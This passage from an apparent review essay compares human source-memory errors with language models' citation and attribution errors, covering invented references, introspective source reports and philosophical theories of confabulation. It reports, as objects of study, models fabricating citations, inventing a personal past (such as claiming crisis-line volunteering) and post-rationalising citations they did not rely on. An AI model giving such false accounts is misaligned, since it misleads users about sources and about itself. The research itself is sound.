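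The opposing view is that cryptomnesia differs from other copying because the person believes the idea is their own. If the woman who suggested carton warnings thought the idea was hers, the old magazine would surprise her and she would probably withdraw her claim. A model may write "we propose a novel method" only because research proposals usually contain that kind of sentence. On this view, if the model has no belief about who had the idea, it has only reused the idea without attribution. Calling this cryptomnesia would credit the model with a state of mind nobody has shown it to have.

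Part of this disagreement can be tested experimentally. Researchers could give a model disguised versions of ideas from its training data, along with similar ideas published after its training ended, and ask which are new. If the model calls both kinds new equally often, it does so out of habit, and its answers are no evidence of what it recognises. But if it recognises most of the old ideas and, when asked to invent something, leaves out the ones it recognises, then the old ideas it still produces would closely resemble people's errors in the generate-new task.

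Such a result would support the first view for novelty, but would not show that the model believes the idea is its own. A model can judge that an idea is missing from the literature without judging that it came up with the idea. Lindsey's experiments with inserted words suggest that models have some information about whether they meant to say a word, but only within the current conversation. There is no comparable evidence for ideas that a model learned in training.

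Sometimes it is the user who believes the idea is new. Mossel observes that models are typically careful not to claim a discovery. When asked, they report only that they could not find the result by searching, and the user then declares it new. If this happened with the carton warning, the man would sincerely believe the idea was new, but he would never have encountered it before. The model would have encountered it, but would have claimed only that its search found nothing, which may be true. The pharmacist would go uncredited, although neither the man nor the model would have satisfied all three conditions for cryptomnesia.

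## Does the human pattern predict the model pattern?

People and language models can both give a right answer and a wrong source. It is tempting to conclude that research on people's source errors will tell us when models make theirs. That argument has three premises:

1. People store content and origin as partly different information, and they infer a source when they remember.
2. Training teaches a model content better than origin, and the model generates a source when it answers.
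3. Systems that are alike in these ways go wrong under like conditions.

If all three are true, whatever makes people misattribute a fact should make models misattribute it too.

The premise about people has the most evidence. Frontal damage can impair source memory while leaving memory for content almost intact, and people who have forgotten who made a medical statement tend to credit the doctor. But people infer only some sources. In Arnold's experiment with the doctor and the lawyer, participants who knew the professions from the start remembered the speaker for an estimated 70% of the statements they detected as old.

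The premise about models applies only to ordinary training. Huang and colleagues gave models extra practice with titles, which greatly improved their citations of science papers but barely changed their answers. Saying that a model generates a source when it answers also explains little, because a model generates everything that way. The information it uses matters more, and within a conversation some of that information exists before anyone asks about sources. *Context or Knowledge* found that a model's source report followed the stored state from its earlier answer, even when the words stayed the same.

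In two of the models, copying one component of that state was enough to change nearly every report. This makes the state look more like a label, which human memories lack according to the source monitoring framework, than a set of details to weigh up. But the paper warns against treating the state as a single label, because the component spans many layers and positions in the text.

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a shop's stock system lists every product but has lost half of the suppliers' names. When someone asks for a missing name, it gives the usual supplier of that kind of product. The system retains content better than sources and infers a source on request, but nobody would expect distraction to increase its errors. The argument works only if people's and models' errors have the same causes. People's errors depend on things like how vividly they pictured an object or how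 hard they worked on an idea, and it is unclear what would correspond to either in a model.

The argument therefore cannot establish how models will behave, but it does supply predictions to test.

### Six predictions

| Prediction from research on people | Verdict for models |
|---|---|
| Content outlasts source | Untested, though models do know content without its source |
| Plausible guesses replace missing sources | Supported |
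| Similar sources cause confusion | Untested for documents; contradicted in a related test with words |
| Linking a fact to its source during learning improves attribution | Supported |
| Stricter instructions at test help | Contradicted in the open models tested |
| Confidence is a weak guide to accuracy | Supported within conversations |

**Content outlasts source.** A person may know both a fact and its source today but only the fact next year. Huang and colleagues' model could answer science questions but not name the source papers. It had never been able to name them, so the result doesn't show that models lose the source first. To test whether they do, researchers could teach a model to name its sources, train it further on unrelated text, and see whether its citations deteriorate sooner than its answers. For a fair comparison, the sources would need to be as short and common as the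 answers.

**Plausible guesses replace missing sources.** Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models from 2024 and 2025 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. For each paper, they compared the model's list of names with the real one. If $M$ names appeared in both lists, $H$ only in the model's and $U$ only in the real one, the error rate was

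$$\frac{H+U}{M+H+U}.$$

Error rates were above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. The prompt called for names only, which discouraged answers such as "I don't know."

Models also invent more references when the topic is obscure, even if they can choose what to cite. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a study in which GPT-4o made up 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. When models invent references, they often attach real researchers' names to titles that don't exist.

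These guesses change when the question is repeated. *GhostCite* (2026) repeatedly asked models for citations and found that real ones recurred more consistently (stability scores of up to 0.58) than invented ones (at most 0.23). CJ, the amnesic boy, also gave different sources for the same abbreviation in different sessions.

Research on people is less helpful for predicting how often a model will guess. The amnesic patients in the 1984 experiment usually did not make up an outside source. Most of the models Topaz and colleagues tested almost never declined to give a reference, but Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the time.

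**Similar sources cause confusion.** The closest test in models concerned related words. People make more source errors when words are related, but this made almost no difference to the models in Ranjan and colleagues' experiments.

Huang and colleagues' best model cited less accurately when many wrong titles resembled the question more closely than the right one did. This does not show whether models confuse similar documents, because the model may have been guessing from the titles. A better test would teach a model invented facts from two similar medical papers, and others from a paper and an advertisement, then compare how often it mixed up the sources in each pair. Researchers would still have to estimate guessing separately, because a model that remembered no sources could also mix up the two papers more often than the paper and the advertisement.

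**Linking a fact to its source during learning improves attribution**, as Khalifa and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found. This only weakly supports the analogy, because practice with facts and titles together should help any model that learns what it trains on. The amount of practice also differs greatly. The neighbour could connect the grapefruit warning with her pharmacist after one conversation, whereas Huang and colleagues' model needed extra text several times the size of the original collection.

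**Stricter test instructions help reduce source errors.** Misleading text stopped affecting Lindsay and Johnson's participants when the test asked where each memory came from. Such methods often work on people, though source training failed against implanted memories.

Zhou and colleagues gave three open models a stricter version of their instruction to name any information that an answer depended on. They told the models to name only information without which the answer would have been different. If there was no such information, the models were to write "none", even if other information agreed with the answer or they had discussed it in their reasoning.

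On the largest set of questions, Qwen3-14B with the instruction named 78% of the user suggestions that had changed its answer, up from 56%. But it also named 44% of those that had made no difference, up from 19%, so its balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.57 for Qwen3-8B, which still named only 19% of the influential suggestions, and from 0.53 to 0.54 for a small DeepSeek model. The instruction mostly changed how often the models named a suggestion and had little effect on how accurately they distinguished influential suggestions from the others. More capable models might benefit more from it.

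In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), users told a model about something they had lived through and invited it to share something similar. The model invented a past on 39% of turns, for example by claiming to have volunteered on a crisis line. Telling the model that it had no past reduced this to 1%, while an unrelated rule did not.

A model can follow an instruction not to claim a personal past without working out where its knowledge came from, because every such claim is false. But it can't rely on a blanket rule to report whether a suggestion changed its answer, because suggestions change only some answers.

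**Confidence is a weak guide to accuracy.** In Ranjan and colleagues' experiments, the models' confidence tracked accuracy in the immediate test but hardly at all after a delay. Similarly, in the human study that supplied the word lists, people were as certain of their wrong source judgements as of their right ones for words they had only imagined. Ranjan and colleagues did not ask models how confident they were about documents from their training.

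Repeating a question may reveal more than asking for a confidence rating. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to report what influenced its answers. The trained model sometimes wrongly credited information that agreed with an answer it would have given anyway. It did so 16% of the time when it had given that answer in all four repeats without the information, and 40% of the time when it had given that answer in only three.

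Models may also contain a sign of reliability that their stated confidence does not reflect. Zhong and colleagues found that before an open model named any authors, its activations carried information about how widely cited the paper was.

### Is the name only a prediction about text?

A rival explanation accounts for most of the supported predictions without comparison to human memory. Models train on papers, articles and web pages that contain citations. When someone asks a model for a source, it predicts what a citation in that position would look like. On this view, the model makes no judgement about where it learned the fact.

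The errors in references fit this explanation well. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), invented and accurate references come from the same graded process. As a paper gains citations, a model gets some of its details right sooner than others. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that the title is usually the most accurate detail and the DOI, a code that identifies the paper online, is the least accurate. A model can partly guess a title because it often describes the subject, whereas the characters in a DOI are largely arbitrary.

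The citations' dates also fit the pattern. GhostCite found that 28% of the generated citations dated 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Researchers have had less time to cite recent papers, and some of those papers may have appeared after the models' training ended.

*Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) argues that scholarly citations record who published an idea first, not where an author got it. A scientist who learned a fact about grapefruit juice from a colleague will still cite the original paper. A model that learned from these citations to predict them perfectly would therefore name the paper that scholars credit.

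One reply is that people also predict sources. Someone who forgets who made a medical statement and credits the doctor is predicting what a doctor would say. Some philosophers go further and treat remembering as a kind of prediction about the past. So showing that a model predicts a source is not enough to show that it does something people don't.

The reply does not prove that the two processes are alike, either. Everything a language model writes is a prediction about text, including any source report that draws on a trace of where the model learned the fact. The disagreement is about whether the prediction uses information about the model's own history or only information about how people usually cite sources. Psychologists face a similar problem when they separate remembered sources from guessed ones.

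Researchers could test this by changing where a model learned a fact while keeping its knowledge of citation habits the same. They could train two copies of a model on two invented trial reports, putting the sentence about lorustatin and grapefruit juice in the first report for one copy and in the second report for the other. Nobody else would cite either report, and the two titles would be equally plausible. If each copy named the report it learned the fact from, general citation habits could not explain the difference between their answers.

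Even then, a model might have learned only that a certain title tends to appear near a certain fact. This also limits what we can conclude from Khalifa and colleagues' model. The identifier followed every sentence in training, so the model could produce it just by predicting text.

A cleaner test would use an origin that the training text does not mention. The work on early and late facts came close, because the model learned to report the training stage of names it had never seen labelled with a stage. It could not have learned this by memorising a citation. This is evidence that a model can be trained to report something about its own history, but not that models do so when they name a paper.

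Within a conversation, the experiments with stored state rule out a simple version of the rival explanation, in which the model predicts a source only from the words available to it when someone asks. But the stored state came from processing earlier text, so the model could still have been predicting the report from a record of that text.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stricter standard for introspection, under which a model's dependence on information must not be predictable from the information itself. They built a classifier that saw only the question and the user's suggested answer. Between an answer that a suggestion had changed and one that merely agreed with a suggestion, the classifier rated the changed answer as more likely to have been influenced 78% of the time. Adding the model's own source report raised this to 87%. The report therefore contained useful information that the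 classifier had missed, but a better classifier might have found it in the question.

### Can a model have source amnesia?

In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) proposed replacing "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, with more specific terms from psychology. One was source amnesia, which they applied to models that generate content without accurately recalling or acknowledging its origin. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then to give a citation. The model named and summarised a paper that does not exist.

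The obvious objection is that amnesia implies an occasion that someone could once have remembered. Someone who only half listened to the radio may never have stored a memory of hearing the programme, but she did hear it. The equivalent for a model is less clear.

Training on a document is the closest candidate for a humanlike source-memory error. Huang and colleagues' model with extra repetition could usually match a title to the full document but rarely to its own answer. This resembles a person who has stored a source but cannot recall it from the fact. The comparison is much weaker if the document had no title, or if the model learned the same fact from thousands of documents and no single one made a difference.

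Detritivores are an example of the second problem. Many textbooks and websites define them, so LLaMA-2 probably had no single source to forget. It would have been better to answer that the definition is common knowledge. Amnesia need not involve inventing a source either, since most of the 1984 patients who forgot the experimenters said they had guessed. Berberette and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and their category of confabulation better describes the paper LLaMA-2 invented.

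They also give a hypothetical example of source amnesia, in which a model's medical answer mixes facts with material from novels because the model cannot distinguish factual sources from fictional ones. As a general claim, that inability is overstated. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, models learned somewhat less from a source that had been unreliable, though the experiments did not show that the models could later name the source.

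The label matters because it suggests a remedy. If a model has stored a source but cannot retrieve it, a better prompt might help. If it never learned the source, developers need to change its training or give it a search tool. "Source misattribution" is a safer name for the error when the cause is unknown.

### Misremembering or confabulating

Philosophers of memory disagree about what separates a distorted memory from an invented one. According to causal theories, remembering an event requires using information retained from experiencing it. The philosopher Sarah Robins uses this requirement to distinguish misremembering from confabulating. In her terms, people who study a list containing "thread" and "haystack" and wrongly remember "needle" are misremembering, because they have retained the list's theme. People who come to believe in a childhood event that never happened have no experience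 of it to draw on, so they are confabulating.

Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, defends a simulation theory instead. In this theory, memory constructs a probable version of a past event and may use no information retained from it. Misremembering and confabulation differ in the reliability of the process behind them. Misremembering is an occasional error by a process that tends to produce accurate results, while confabulation comes from an unreliable process.

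Michaelian describes a man with a severe head injury who said he had won a race the day before and received a piece of meat, which someone had put on his right knee. The man had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race. His story combined real fragments from different events, much as an invented reference combines a real author with a title that doesn't exist. An invention that contains real fragments is not necessarily a distorted memory.

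These theories concern events in a person's own past, so they apply to a model's references only by analogy. With training on a paper in place of experiencing an event, they classify some references differently:

| Reference that a model gives | Causal theory | Simulation theory |
|---|---|---|
| A famous paper with one wrong co-author | Misremembering | Misremembering |
| An obscure paper with a similar title and the wrong journal | Misremembering, if the model retained the title | Confabulation |
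| A paper with no real counterpart, on an obscure topic | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The right title, guessed from the topic | Not remembering | Remembering, if such guesses are usually right |

Nature (2026) reports a case like that of the obscure paper. The researcher Guillaume Cabanac found a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 but never formally published. The citation named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to his preprint. He suspected that an AI had invented the citation. If a model did produce it and had retained part of Cabanac's title, the model was misremembering by Robins's standard. It was probably confabulating by Michaelian's standard, because models are so often wrong about little-known papers.

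It can be hard to tell what a model has retained. Zhong and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice test on papers whose authors the models had failed to name, and concluded that the models had mostly learned the authors but could not retrieve them. Yet when they searched two open collections of training text, the least-cited papers hardly appeared. The search may have missed many mentions because it was sensitive to small differences in punctuation and capitalisation. Even if a model recognises the right authors in a list, it may have used none of that knowledge when it invented others.

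The simulation theory avoids this problem, but anyone applying it has to specify which process they are judging. Guessing a title from the topic works well for Wikipedia and badly for the fictional documents that Huang and colleagues used. The same guess could therefore count as remembering for Wikipedia and confabulating for the fictional documents. For references in general, the theory implies that a model can misremember a famous paper and confabulate an obscure one in the same reply.

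Michaelian adds the category of relearning, in which all the content comes from outside memory. A man who reads about a holiday in his diary and repeats the entry, believing that he remembers the holiday, has relearned it. A model that copies a title from a page it has just fetched does something similar, but it misattributes the title only if it presents it as coming from its training.

A reference can also be accurate even though the answer came from somewhere else. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied models that cite retrieved documents and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the cited document. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from what it already believes and then finds a document to match.

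A post-rationalised citation resembles what Michaelian calls veridical confabulation, in which an unreliable process happens to produce something true. But the citation is not right by luck, because the model picks a document that fits its answer.

### Who is responsible for the source?

Radu and Rocher (2026) argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* that researchers who use generated text must take responsibility for every claim in it and credit ideas to their original authors, partly because a model cannot be accountable for the choices of its developers and users. This would be true even if the model never named a wrong source, so better citations would not fully answer their argument.

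They also warn that careless citation favours famous researchers and leaves out people who already get too little credit, including women, beginners and amateurs. Zhong and colleagues' results give this worry some support, because the models were much worse at naming who wrote rarely cited papers. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether the models were worse at naming women or amateurs when their papers were equally well cited.

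If scholarly credit goes to whoever published an idea first, a researcher who gets an idea from a model is responsible for searching the literature for earlier versions, as she would be if she had thought of it herself. She does not need to know which documents influenced the model, which even its developers may be unable to identify. Her search is most likely to miss the little-known authors whom Radu and Rocher want to protect.
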